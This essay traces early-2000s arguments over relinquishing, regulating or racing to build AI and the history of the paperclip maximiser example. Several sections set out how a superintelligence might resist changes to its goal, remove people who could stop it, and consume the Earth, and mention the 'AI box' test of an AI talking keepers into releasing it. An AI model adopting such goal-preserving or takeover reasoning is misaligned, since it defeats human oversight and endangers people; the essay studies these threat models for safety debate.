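The best-known proposal came from outside the transhumanist lists. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, dated his unease about the coming century from a chance meeting with Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. In his Wired article *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger the human species. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". According to an account of the article carried by IATP, an American policy institute, he saw no realistic alternative. He cited as a precedent the United States government's decision to abandon biological weapons, and thought that verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

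Transhumanists disliked relinquishment on principle. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply by a founder of the Extropy Institute, placed Joy in a "centuries-old procession" of authoritarians hostile to the pursuit of knowledge. Yudkowsky's objection, in the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, was more practical. He pointed out that a society can do without cloning or genetically modified food by keeping them rare, so a secret clinic abroad does not defeat the policy. But he called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic" technologies, meaning that a single success anywhere could change everything, so relinquishment fails unless nobody ever develops them.

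Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could bring about a worldwide relinquishment of AI. Joy kept writing that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that a "we" capable of that decision could end world hunger a lot more easily. At most, he thought, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computers would keep getting faster, bringing AI within reach of a country outside the agreement, then of some faction, then of a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested the worldwide relinquishment of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, as a test case for anyone who proposed halting progress in computers as well.

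This is a good argument against relying on a permanent ban, but it is less convincing against delay. Yudkowsky accepted that relinquishment could make sense if getting a technology a few years later was worth having a non-compliant state or faction develop it first. He did not estimate the benefit of the delay or the harm of letting such a group go first. Instead he repeated his point that frightened people choose badly among risks. That may be true, but a policy can be right even if many of its supporters are panicking.

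Yudkowsky was almost as hostile to regulation. Every proposal he had heard would require AI designs to include some supposedly unbreakable, unremovable feature, in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought these safeguards treated the AI as an enemy to be restrained, when an AI that had stopped wanting to be Friendly was already a lost cause. But he expected a committee to find them plausible and Congress to end up enforcing them.

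Even with the right theory, he doubted that an inspector could check the features that mattered. Guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that a self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check whether a device does this. Friendliness seemed to him more like modular programming, the practice of writing software in cleanly separated parts. A law can only force a programmer who doesn't understand the idea to write code that looks modular.

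Yudkowsky accepted that a review board would be useful if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, even if the board understood Friendly AI less well than the average researcher. But he worried that the board might cause chaos in all the other projects, and he preferred to trust that the most capable researchers would have the most advanced projects. He did not conclude that the case for a board grows stronger over time, but this follows if he was right about the effect of faster computers, because an incompetent project then becomes more likely each year to be in the lead.

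He favoured "selective support", which means choosing the technology one likes and trying to accelerate it. A ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough power to pass it, while even a small donation to a Friendly AI project might do some good. Besides running its own project, the Singularity Institute tried to convert other AI projects to Friendly AI and spread the theory as widely as it could. Those two activities are hardly racing, since they make it matter less who wins, and a group that cared only about finishing first would have kept the theory to itself.

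### The quarrel of June 2002

A year later the most determined opposition came from the Extropians list. Eugene Leitl, who had doubted in 2001 that Yudkowsky had a real project, now argued that nobody should be attempting one. In May 2002 Lee Corbin, another list member, wrote that it was very important to give AIs a built-in incentive to be reasonably nice to humans. Leitl replied that "reasonably nice" was not enough. He argued that a self-improving AI would pass through vast unexplored territory as it grew and that most paths through it were not friendly, so the designers' list of constraints could have no gaps.

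The argument resumed on 8 June under the heading "fluffy funny or hungry beaver?" Corbin put the case for a race plainly. He feared that the winning group would be first because it had left out the "touchy-feely stuff" that would, as a by-product, save his life. He therefore wanted people to encourage AI groups to build in something nice. Leitl wanted to discourage any group heading for human-level AI, though he had no objection to AI at the level of an insect or small mammal. He mocked the idea of getting there first with one's own flavour of Singularity by asking whether readers preferred vanilla or banana daiquiri.

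Leitl thought that a runaway seed AI would by default produce "Blight", which he defined as the "termination of local life by side effects". Blight is the name of a malignant superintelligence in a novel by Vernor Vinge. Leitl expected people to die because they thought slowly, had bodies made of flesh and depended on one vulnerable ecosystem, while something much faster pursued its own growth. He was not predicting a war with machines that hated people.

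He called the period when people remained so exposed a window of vulnerability. Until it closed, he wanted to reduce the rate of the most dangerous experiments and push for technologies that would make people harder to kill. His favourite was uploading, which means scanning a human brain so that a computer can run it. Uploaded people could think at a computer's speed and would no longer need the Earth's ecology. He thought they could eventually confront a runaway AI "as meaningful players".

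In his longest reply, on 9 June, Yudkowsky rejected the suggestion that he considered extinction inevitable. He assumed that the outcome would be either a successful Singularity or human extinction, and that it could go either way. Anything that brought in "the transhuman cavalry" would count as a win, but a Friendly AI seemed to him the closest route. He thought uploading was hopelessly far behind. A world with enough computing power to upload millions of people would also have plenty of machines in basements, and he thought someone would surely have used one to create an AI already.

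Yudkowsky also expected a slowdown to restrain universities and non-profit groups before companies, companies before the military, and liberal democracies before rogue states. It could therefore succeed in slowing research overall and still make things worse by changing who built a superintelligence first. Leitl had no real answer to this in the June thread. But Yudkowsky did not show that a university's AI would be safer than an army's, and his account of Friendliness made safety depend mainly on whether the builders understood the theory.

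In the same message, Yudkowsky answered Leitl's prediction of Blight by denying that disaster was the normal outcome. With the computing power then available, he said, there was no reason to assume that somebody clever enough to build a seed AI would get it wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the case for a race. If whoever managed to build an AI in 2002 would probably make it safe, losing to them would not matter much. Yudkowsky even said that the result could be exactly the same if another sufficiently competent group built the AI.

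The phrase "at current levels of computing power" partly reconciles the two claims. A project could hurry to finish before faster computers let less able people build AI. Leitl believed that practically every builder would fail, including Yudkowsky, in which case finishing first would be no achievement. The argument for racing against other projects is strongest somewhere between these two positions, when one's own AI would probably be safe and a rival's probably would not.

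Yudkowsky repeatedly asked what Leitl proposed to do instead. In a private chat, Leitl had once described a small group of uploaded people who would hold off on improving their own intelligence, scan a few million others and distribute them around the solar system before anybody built an AI. He now called this scenario too idiotic for general discussion. When asked for a better one, he admitted he had none and said he was "just a monkey". Yudkowsky said he could only choose a scenario that somebody had worked out in enough detail to examine. That is a reasonable way to choose between plans, but Leitl could be right that a plan was too dangerous even if he had no alternative.

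### Who may take the risk for everyone?

Leitl also objected that a very small group would write down whatever it took to be the consensus of the day and impose it on everyone through a "despot proxy". Yudkowsky replied that any personal influence is undue when humanity's whole future is at stake, and that he intended Friendly AI to solve that problem. The AI would study how its programmers formed and revised moral judgements, rather than simply adopt their opinions. It would learn that process in terms not specific to them, treating them only as sample human beings. If Leitl turned out to be the saner of the two, a Friendly AI built by Yudkowsky should have no special reason to side with Yudkowsky.

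Leitl said he didn't trust Yudkowsky, or "anybody who goes on two legs", to build a runaway AI, Friendly or otherwise. Yudkowsky answered, "Okay, turn the problem over to a Friendly AI." But somebody would have to build that AI first, and Leitl was disputing whether anyone had the right to. Leitl pointed out that creating an entity to make such a decision is itself a decision. Yudkowsky agreed, but said he didn't exert undue influence over that decision.

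They were talking about different kinds of influence. If Yudkowsky's design worked, it would keep the programmers' personal tastes out of the future, but a few people would still have launched it without giving the rest of humanity a say in whether to risk its failure.

They also disagreed about whether a single mind should ever have complete power. Leitl thought absolute enforcement was evil no matter what enforced it. He preferred a consensus among many parties, because none of them would be omnipotent and the rules could adapt. Yudkowsky wrote that a moral system is still a moral system however many "nodes" it runs on, and that groups can make moral errors just as individuals can. He repeated that a Friendly AI need not be a singleton.

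Leitl's preference makes more sense as a point about recovering from mistakes. If one of many roughly equal parties goes wrong, the others can resist it, but nobody can resist a mistaken singleton. Yudkowsky expected the AI to catch its creators' mistakes, but only "if the mind can see the mistake as a mistake". If the AI's idea of a mistake was wrong, nothing outside the AI could correct it.

### Could anyone slow AI down?

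The cryptographer Hal Finney complained that both men were taking rapid progress for granted. He saw little evidence that AI was on a successful path. His example was Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to collect common-sense knowledge, which had recently received a burst of publicity but which he considered a massive failure. Yudkowsky believed he had a plan that might produce AI within a few years, but as far as Finney knew, no mainstream AI researcher had endorsed it. He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might pose severe problems long before AI did.

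Finney's doubt weakens the case for cutting corners on safety. Saving three months that way would help a project a good deal if superintelligence were a year away, but very little if it were thirty years away. A long wait would also give governments time to negotiate. But Bostrom's reason for haste, the danger of nanotechnology arriving first, would remain.

Michael Roy Ames (2002) argued that nobody could enforce a slowdown, because millions of computers around the world could run the experiments and it was "literally impossible" to curtail them. He compared AI to a double-edged sword that bad people would probably pick up whether or not good people did. He equated relinquishment with suicide and said he would not stop trying. He accepted Leitl's statement that any successful experiment was very likely to blight the Earth, but thought it left out the equally strong chance that AI would become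 humanity's most powerful ally.

A few days later, in *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, Rafal Smigrodzki (2002) asked Leitl how many policemen and soldiers his slowdown would need to hold AI back until uploading was ready, and what kind of laws. Smigrodzki found uploading more appealing, but feared that Yudkowsky was right and that the best course was to "escape forward" by building a Friendly AI.

Leitl listed some measures, warning that he had no time for a proper analysis. He would make software vendors liable for insecure systems, break up the monopolies, and install equipment that could monitor network traffic and cut off parts of the network. These measures would leave a growing AI with fewer computers to take over. The authorities would also track published research, hardware purchases and competent AI researchers, and require strict containment for dangerous work. He claimed only that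 all this would lower the risk, with tolerable side effects.

Smigrodzki noted that most AI researchers planned to develop their systems locally, so network controls would affect an AI's spread but not its creation. Preventing its creation would require something close to a world government, which would monitor all advanced computers and be willing to destroy dissenting nations. Without such controls, competition between countries would ensure that well-funded military laboratories built an AI first. He thought governments could impose these controls but would not be frightened enough to do so until it was too late.

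Leitl had a more modest model in mind, the rules for genetic engineering with dangerous pathogens. That work needs trained experts, large facilities and a supply of particular parts, and Leitl thought AI would too. He believed a team would have to breed a human-level AI with evolutionary methods rather than write it by hand, which would take so much hardware that nobody could miss the facility. He thought the sudden disappearance of several key researchers would also reveal a project.

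Smigrodzki replied that there were places in autocratic states where even a nuclear weapons project could go unnoticed, never mind "a bunch of geeks with workstations". Leitl wasn't interested in the geeks, because he thought they would get nowhere. Their disagreement about policy was largely about hardware. Smigrodzki expected a desktop computer to match the human brain by 2020, after which even religious fanatics might assemble a godlike AI from downloaded parts. Leitl thought the necessary circuits would take until at least 2040, though he called that date meaningless. If human-level AI runs on an ordinary PC, Ames was right that inspectors would have nothing to inspect. They would have something to inspect if it needs a conspicuous building full of machines, but an autocratic state could still keep them out.

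Smigrodzki thought Leitl was inconsistent to be outraged by the danger of current Friendly AI efforts while dismissing them as too incompetent to get started. Leitl admitted that no current project was a threat, and wrote that if he thought such efforts had a chance, he would "use plastique, not words". But he worried that the ideas might inspire people more likely to succeed. This was a fair concern, and it applied to the whole debate, because anyone who argued in public that the first superintelligence would settle the future was also publicizing how much there was to gain by building it first.

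### Hibbard's case for regulation

Bill Hibbard (2003), a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought regulating AI was more sensible than either rushing to build a Friendly AI or banning AI. On 26 May 2003 he told SL4 that governments could ban AI, leave it unregulated or regulate it. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a ban was technically impossible. He thought leaving AI unregulated was politically impossible and would make an unsafe Singularity almost certain. He called regulation "the best choice among a set of bad alternatives".

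Hibbard disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about timing. He thought that real machine intelligence was probably decades away, because no current research was making progress on connecting words like "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. The Singularity would take years or decades more, since even a very intelligent machine would need a lot of experience to develop good judgement. He expected the public to notice the first intelligent machines and be frightened of them because of films they had seen. Politicians would then no more tolerate unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. He did not want rules to start immediately, because he thought they would be counterproductive while nobody had anything close to real intelligence.

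Ben Goertzel had already suggested in the same discussion that this was the main division. Regulation and careful peer review may help if AI arrives gradually, but they are of little use if one system takes off suddenly after a radical insight. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard conceded that regulation would be too late if the Singularity came too fast for governments to react.

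Hibbard responded to several objections to his proposal. The most important for the race was that rules would slow the projects that obeyed them and let an outlaw finish first. He answered that the outlaw would be handicapped too, because it would have to hide its large computers, designers and network use, while companies and government agencies put their resources into safe AI. He could imagine the United States starting something like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, for this purpose. To show the resources available, he listed the country's $10 trillion economy, $2.3 trillion federal budget and $0.4 trillion defence budget.

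This is the best reply anyone made to Yudkowsky's claim that slowing down would favour the wrong people. Yudkowsky assumed that the law would only slow the projects that followed it. Hibbard realised that a government can also give those projects money and staff, and can hinder the others. His reply works best within one country. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem", and he could only hope that non-democracies would go on disappearing and that the richer democracies would finish first. Smigrodzki had already given the reason to doubt this.

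Hibbard was also more confident than Yudkowsky that inspectors could tell a safe AI from an unsafe one. He wanted designers to have to prove safety to regulators, as they must with other dangerous technologies, and he rejected the idea that government employees were too stupid to understand. He said nobody could trace an AI's detailed thoughts, but one could predict that it would try to satisfy the values built into its learning, so regulators should concentrate on those values. This gives inspectors something definite to check, but it helps only if they know which values are safe, and Hibbard's own choice, human happiness, was soon disputed.

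### Rushing or taking care

A small calculation helps to separate these disagreements. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** Suppose a project can rush or take care. If it rushes, it has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first and its AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If it takes care, it has only a 20 per cent chance of finishing first, but its AI is 90 per cent likely to be safe. When it loses, everything depends on the rival's AI. With r as the chance that the rival's AI is safe, the chance of a good outcome is

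rushing: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × r = 0.30 + 0.4r

taking care: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × r = 0.18 + 0.8r

The two are equal when r is 30 per cent. The last column of the table shows the result if the project gives up and its rival continues alone.

| Chance that the rival's AI is safe | Rush | Take care | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 26% | 10% |
| 30% | 42% | 42% | 30% |
| 40% | 46% | 50% | 40% |

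Rushing does better against a reckless rival, by 34 per cent to 26, but taking care does better against a moderately careful one, by 50 per cent to 46. A project therefore has to estimate its competition before deciding how much to hurry, and in 2002 nobody knew who the competitors would be, what methods they would use or when they would build. If Yudkowsky was right that a capable builder would usually succeed, r was high and there was no reason to cut corners.

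The project also has to judge how safe its own AI would be. Suppose that a rushed AI has a 30 per cent chance of being safe, but its builders believe the chance is 50 per cent. Against the reckless rival, rushing then gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 22 per cent, which is worse than the 26 per cent for taking care. The builders would still rush, because they are relying on the higher figure. In Leitl's view, the chance of safety is tiny in every case, and the project's choice makes almost no difference because the only good result is that nobody finishes, which the table does not include.

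It also treats r as fixed, when the project can change it. If the project rushes and its rivals find out, they may rush too, which lowers r and makes rushing look wise. Persuading rivals to take more care raises r. Against the reckless rival, the project gains 8 percentage points by changing from care to haste. It gains 24 points if it stays careful and persuades that rival to take enough care to raise r from 10 to 40 per cent. In this example, the Singularity Institute would do more good by persuading other projects to take care than by trying to beat them.

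The biggest omission is an agreement to slow everyone down. Suppose all the leading projects agree to take the same care, so that the first AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe whoever builds it. Suppose also that if the agreement collapses, the project has the same 26 per cent chance of a good outcome as if it had taken care alone against the reckless rival. The agreement is then a better bet than rushing, which has a 34 per cent chance of a good outcome, as long as the agreement has more than a one-in-eight chance of holding.

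Yudkowsky would have said that this is too favourable to the agreement, because honest projects lose ground while the cheats carry on. If a cheat is certain to win after a collapse, the chance of a good outcome in that case falls to 10 per cent, and the agreement needs a 30 per cent chance of holding before it beats rushing. His objection more than doubles the chance required, but to rule out an agreement with these numbers, he would still have to show that its chance of holding was below 30 per cent. He called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility", but he was describing a ban that had to bind everybody forever. An agreement among the leading projects to go more slowly would have to last only until one of them had built a safe AI.

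## Who first used paperclips as the example?

When Leitl argued with Yudkowsky in June 2002, he called what a runaway AI would produce "Blight". By the summer of 2003, both Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written about a machine whose goal was paperclips. The earliest known use is in Yudkowsky's email of 11 March 2003. Bostrom presented the first proper description about four and a half months later. The surviving evidence does not establish which of them thought of the example, or whether they both got it from somebody else.

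### The email and the conference paper

In his message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky wrote that hostile AIs disturbed him more because he expected them to have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". In the same thread he gave AIXI-tl as an example of a system that was "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical recipe for an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward, and AIXI-tl is a version with limits on computing time and program length. The paperclips therefore seem to have come up in an argument about whether such a machine would have any inner life.

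Yudkowsky did not explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea. This is only weak evidence that the example had been used before, because readers who had never seen it could still understand his sentence.

Bostrom was writing for strangers and introduced the example more carefully. In a list of ways artificial minds might differ from human ones, he wrote that a superintelligence could have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, in the passage about the paperclip factories, he returned "to the earlier example" to illustrate a mistake by well-meaning programmers. He was referring to the example in his own list, not to another author's.

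The reference on Bostrom's website places the paper on pages 12 to 17 of a 2003 conference volume edited by I. Smit and others. More exact dates come from a report by an AI model, Claude, reproduced in a forum comment. The report places the conference in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August 2003. The paper is missing from the Internet Archive's 29 July copy of Bostrom's home page but appears in the 5 August copy. Copies of the paper from August 2003, December 2003 and April 2004 are identical, so he did not add the paperclip example to the web version during those months.

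These dates show who first used the example in a surviving text, but they are much weaker evidence of who thought of it. Authors usually submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom could have been writing his in March or earlier. His reference list dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, although Yudkowsky published it in June 2001. If 2003 is when Bostrom looked at the web page, he was still working on his references that year, but he could have written the paperclip passages before or after that.

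The two men also knew each other's work. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky on Friendliness and on the "AI box" experiment, a test of whether an AI could talk its keepers into releasing it. In September 2003, about six weeks after the paper went online, Bostrom was the guest in an SL4 chat. Either man could have mentioned paperclips to the other privately, without leaving a public record. If Yudkowsky was alluding to Bostrom's paper in March, he must have seen a draft or heard about it, because it wasn't online until the summer.

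Bostrom credited nobody for the paperclip example. He cited a web page for the box experiment, so he had no general objection to crediting informal work. He may have considered the example his own, regarded it as common property, or thought it too slight to need a reference.

A shared conversation is a more natural explanation than the two men thinking of paperclips independently, though it doesn't settle which of them suggested the example. Paperclips are an obvious choice for anyone who wants a cheap, dull, mass-produced object, but it would be quite a coincidence for two members of one small circle to choose them within five months.

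### Searching the archives

The AI model's report also describes the fullest published search of the mailing lists. According to the report, the search covered all 21,302 messages in the SL4 archive, as well as the Extropians archive, and found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. The report dates the first discussion of them on SL4 to June 2004.

The June date is wrong. Yudkowsky wrote to the SL4 mailing list about a "paperclip optimization process" on 15 February 2004, in a discussion of whether an AI spread over enormous distances would stay in agreement with itself. He had argued that distant parts of a machine with the goal of turning everything into paperclips would have no reason to conflict. They might learn different things, but learning would only make them better at pursuing that goal, not change it.

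Keith Henson, another list member, objected that the machine might start to wonder what paperclips were for. It might switch from metal to plastic, start making report covers, and finally reconsider the need to hold papers together and make magnetic media instead. Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was replying to a message that already mentioned paperclips, so the example had reached SL4 at least one message earlier.

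The search therefore missed a message in an archive it was said to cover, although the message contains the search term and is four months older than the earliest one reported. This makes the failure to find anything before March 2003 much weaker evidence that nothing earlier exists. The Extropians archive is also about six times as large as SL4's. A search for "paperclip" would miss any message that used only "paper clips", the spelling Henson used.

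The March email is thus the earliest known example, and someone with a better search could still find an older one.

### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky believes that an older message exists. Asked about the example on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018, he said, "As far as I know, it's me." He explained that people had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips". His claim is conditional, since the example could have started in a conversation, or in a draft on Bostrom's computer, and reached the list only later.

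In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he thought he had sent to either the Extropians or SL4. He remembered writing about losing control of an AI's utility function, the formal statement of what it values. In the message as he remembered it, the most efficient way to satisfy that function was to make "tiny molecules shaped like paperclips". The AI model's report found no public sign that anyone had produced the message.

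The known sentence from March 2003 does not match this description, since it doesn't mention molecules or explain how anyone lost control. Either the message he remembers is still missing, or he has combined an early remark with an explanation he worked out later, and both are believable.

In his 2008 essay, he recalled having doubts about a paperclip superintelligence that lasted into 2002. If he used that example at the time, it is older than the March email. But he wrote the essay five years after Bostrom's paper, when paperclips were the obvious way to describe such a machine, so he may have used a newer example to describe an old doubt.

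The molecules also suggest an AI that ended up with a goal nobody had chosen, whereas the programmers in Bostrom's version chose the goal badly. The question of who used the example first has therefore become mixed up with a dispute about what it was supposed to mean.

### How the credit changed

Accounts of who first used the paperclip example have changed over the years. The wiki on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, used to credit Bostrom. The *Paperclip maximizer* page from the old version of the wiki includes the words "First described by Bostrom (2003)".

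The revision history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site with the same wiki text, shows that one edit replaced Bostrom's paper with "conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom (circa 2003)". Another removed the conversations and credited Yudkowsky with the first mention, on the Extropians list. A version of the LessWrong page last edited on 5 April 2023, two months after the $200 offer, has a new title, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*.

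The conversation in the middle version would explain the coincidence well. But the edit gives no date more exact than "circa 2003" and no testimony from either man, so there is no evidence here that the conversation took place.

The first and last versions are compatible if one takes their verbs literally. As far as anyone can tell, Yudkowsky was the first to mention such a machine and Bostrom was the first to describe it. The renamed page still quotes Bostrom's words about what the machine would do to the Earth and then to space.

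Wikipedia's editors took longer to change their account. A February 2022 copy of the article *Instrumental convergence* presents the paperclip maximiser as a thought experiment that Bostrom described in 2003, and a copy from March 2026 has the same wording. By that autumn the editors had included both Yudkowsky's March post and Bostrom's paper, without deciding who invented the example. This account is the most defensible because it only reports two dated texts.

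### The Riemann Hypothesis and older examples

The story of a machine that uses up the world to complete a harmless-sounding task is older than both texts. *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, already contained the sceptic's example of an AI that destroys the solar system to solve the Riemann Hypothesis. Later in the document, Yudkowsky named this the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". He did not claim to have invented it, and introduced it as a variant of "one of the most frequently asked failures of Friendliness".

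Yudkowsky called the general error a "subgoal stomp", meaning that a step towards a goal undermines the goal. For example, a citizen might ask a Friendly AI for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. If the AI doesn't think far enough ahead, it may not notice that dismantling the solar system to find one would be bad for the citizen. He compared this to putting on your shoes before your socks.

He was not very worried about that version. The AI could start with a crude check, such as how many grams of matter a plan would affect, and think much harder about plans with large effects. An AI intelligent enough to convert the solar system should also be intelligent enough to notice that doing so would be unfriendly. If the problem were serious, he expected programmers to see many smaller mistakes of the same kind in the laboratory first.

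The catastrophe could also happen if the programmers made the proof the AI's top goal, or even its only one. The AI would then have no larger purpose to violate. People who want a proof also want somebody to be alive to read it, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. That context is lost when programmers take what is only a subgoal for them and make it the AI's top goal.

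Bostrom described the same machine two years later, but with a different product. Yudkowsky thought that giving an AI such a goal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", though he complained that people worried about "controlling" AIs often made subtler forms of the same proposal. Bostrom, by contrast, thought "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make the mistake.

Many writers credit the Riemann example to Marvin Minsky. The usual source is the 2003 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which reports that Minsky "once suggested" that a program designed to solve the Riemann Hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Russell and Norvig do not say when or where he suggested this, and their 2003 edition appeared after *Creating Friendly AI*. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*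 says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him.

Minsky belonged to the Extropians list, so he could easily have been the source of the objection that Yudkowsky kept hearing, but he could also have picked it up there. Without a dated statement from Minsky, the credit rests on the textbook's account.

The same LessWrong page connects the example with James P. Hogan's 1979 novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, which it mentions in connection with dangerous behaviour that emerges without anyone designing it, and with the "Devil's Contract", in which someone gets what he asked for in a form he never wanted. Yudkowsky distinguished a "diabolic" version, where the one granting the wish twists it on purpose, from a "golemic" one, where a servant carries it out literally. Bostrom drew on the same tradition, which predates both men, when he warned that we should be careful what we wish for from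 a superintelligence, "because we might get it".

Paperclips changed the Riemann example in one way, by giving the AI a goal it can never finish. A proof is what Yudkowsky called a "once-off" goal, because no later event can undo the achievement. He thought an AI that had achieved such a goal might fall idle, carry on with some leftover subgoal, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". If more computing power or machinery could always advance the goal a little further, he expected an AI without Friendly goals to want the whole solar system, however small the gain. Making as many paperclips as possible is a goal of this kind.

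## What does the paperclip example show about indifference to human values?

Bostrom's two passages about paperclips take up only a few lines of his 2003 paper, and neither mentions anyone dying. Readers have to infer the deaths from his argument. A superintelligence could have any final goal, even a worthless one, and would resist attempts to change it. If that goal were making paperclips, it would use whatever matter helped it make more, and people would come to harm even though the machine was not hostile to them.

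### From an arbitrary goal to a ruined planet

The first passage comes under the heading that artificial minds "need not have humanlike motives". Just before the paperclips, Bostrom gave a more cheerful example, a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and that has no desire to rebel. A machine that need not share human resentment also need not share human kindness or boredom, so it could go on making paperclips for ever. People who hope to build a Friendly AI also rely on the heading's claim, because they want to choose the goal a superintelligence pursues.

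Suppose a programmer sees the danger and offers to make the machine care about people instead. The machine predicts that it will make a billion billion paperclips with its present goal, but only enough for the world's offices with the new one. It judges these futures only by the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should refuse, even if it understands that it would be content with the new goal.

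Bostrom argued that a truly friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, because a friend who tries to turn himself into somebody who wants to hurt you is not your friend. The paperclip maximiser would keep its goal for the same reason. He limited this argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, since humans have a "complicated evolved mental ecology" of competing drives and may have no top goal at all. He thought this was a good reason to give a superintelligence an explicit top goal, but he did not mention that the same structure would also preserve a mistaken goal.

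A paperclip maximiser can always use more metal, so it could mine a wheat field, and its goal gives it no reason to leave the field alone. If nobody can stop it, the farmers lose the field whatever the machine thinks of them. Hatred would in some ways be easier to deal with, because an enemy who wants revenge or obedience can get it and stop.

### Why a dull object?

Bostrom never explained why he chose paperclips. The only clue in his paper is the phrase "completely arbitrary", which suggests that almost any object would have done, provided that nobody would think it worth having in unlimited amounts. Some readers would admire the motive of a machine that covered the Earth with laboratories to cure a disease, or approve of the result if it filled space with blissfully happy minds. But nobody wants a universe of paperclips, so readers can agree that the outcome is terrible and turn to how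 it came about.

In 2001, Yudkowsky had not wanted readers to reason from film villains. The paperclip example also avoids that comparison, because people don't have human rivals who are obsessed with paperclips. The goal is easy to measure, so it is clear which of two plans the machine would prefer.

Paperclips have drawbacks as an example. Real paperclips hold paper together, so people keep expecting the machine to take that purpose into account, as Keith Henson did on SL4. The example also draws attention away from a less obvious failure that Bostrom described in his next sentence. A superintelligence might create a future that we would now judge desirable but that turns out to be a "false utopia", in which people have permanently lost things essential to their flourishing. That machine would be much closer to what its designers wanted, and they might be slow to notice anything wrong.

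### How many paperclips is a person worth?

The machine would have only a very weak motive to kill us for our atoms, although people often summarise the example that way. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for about four paperclips if each is one gram of pure iron.

| Source | Iron | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 4 grams | 4 |
| Eight billion people | 32,000 tonnes | 32 billion |
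| The Earth | 2 × 10²¹ tonnes | 2 × 10²⁷ |

All human bodies together contain about 32,000 tonnes of iron, which the world's steelworks produce in about nine minutes. The Earth is roughly one-third iron and would yield about 60 million billion times as many paperclips. If the machine used up the planet's iron at a steady rate over a year, the iron in human bodies would last half a billionth of a second. Humans would still be a tiny share of the material if the machine could use every element. At 50 kilograms each, eight billion people weigh 400 million tonnes, and the Earth is about 15 trillion times as heavy.

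People would die because they need the planet. Most of the Earth's iron is in its core, and long before the machine dug that out, its mines, factories and waste heat would destroy the farmland and air people depend on. To keep humanity alive where it is, the machine would have to spare the Earth, forgoing 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips instead of 32 billion.

It might also remove people because they could interfere. Suppose that they have only a one-in-a-trillion chance of stopping it before it uses up the Earth. The expected loss is

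10⁻¹² × 2 × 10²⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁵ paperclips

which is about 60,000 times as many as it could make from their bodies. The machine would therefore have a reason to get people out of the way early, unless attacking them was riskier than leaving them alone or it still needed them to run its power stations.

A superintelligence might leave the Earth. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber argued, in remarks a reader quoted on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog in 2016, that very intelligent machines would mostly be interested in one another, just as people are mostly interested in people. He pointed out that we are much cleverer than ants and have not exterminated them. Another reader thought the machine would find more atoms and energy away from the Earth.

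These reasons do not apply to a paperclip maximiser, though they may be good reasons to expect some other superintelligences to leave us alone. It doesn't need to find people interesting, and it can use the Earth as well as the rest of space. The Sun contains more than a thousand times as much iron as the Earth, so a machine able to mine the Sun would lose less than a tenth of one per cent of its paperclips by sparing our planet. A human tycoon might well accept that loss, but the machine would have no reason to, because it cares only about making paperclips.

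The outcome depends heavily on the machine caring about nothing except paperclips. If it cared about people even slightly, and could get nearly all the paperclips it wanted elsewhere, it might leave the Earth to humanity. The example shows what complete indifference would lead to, but not that every machine with imperfect values would do the same.

### From paperclips to every other goal

Bostrom's paper contains the example but no general theory of how such machines behave. The best-known statement that such machines need not hate anyone is in Yudkowsky's chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which he had drafted by the end of August 2006. The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing an AI with molecular nanotechnology, able to rearrange all the matter in the solar system. It would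 not need robot armies or blackmail, because the rearrangement itself would be fatal unless the AI took into account its effect on people.

In the same chapter he warned against what he called the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a powerful intelligence will do something just because it could. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but that is no reason to expect it to. Likewise, predicting that it would take the Earth apart requires an argument that starts from its goals.

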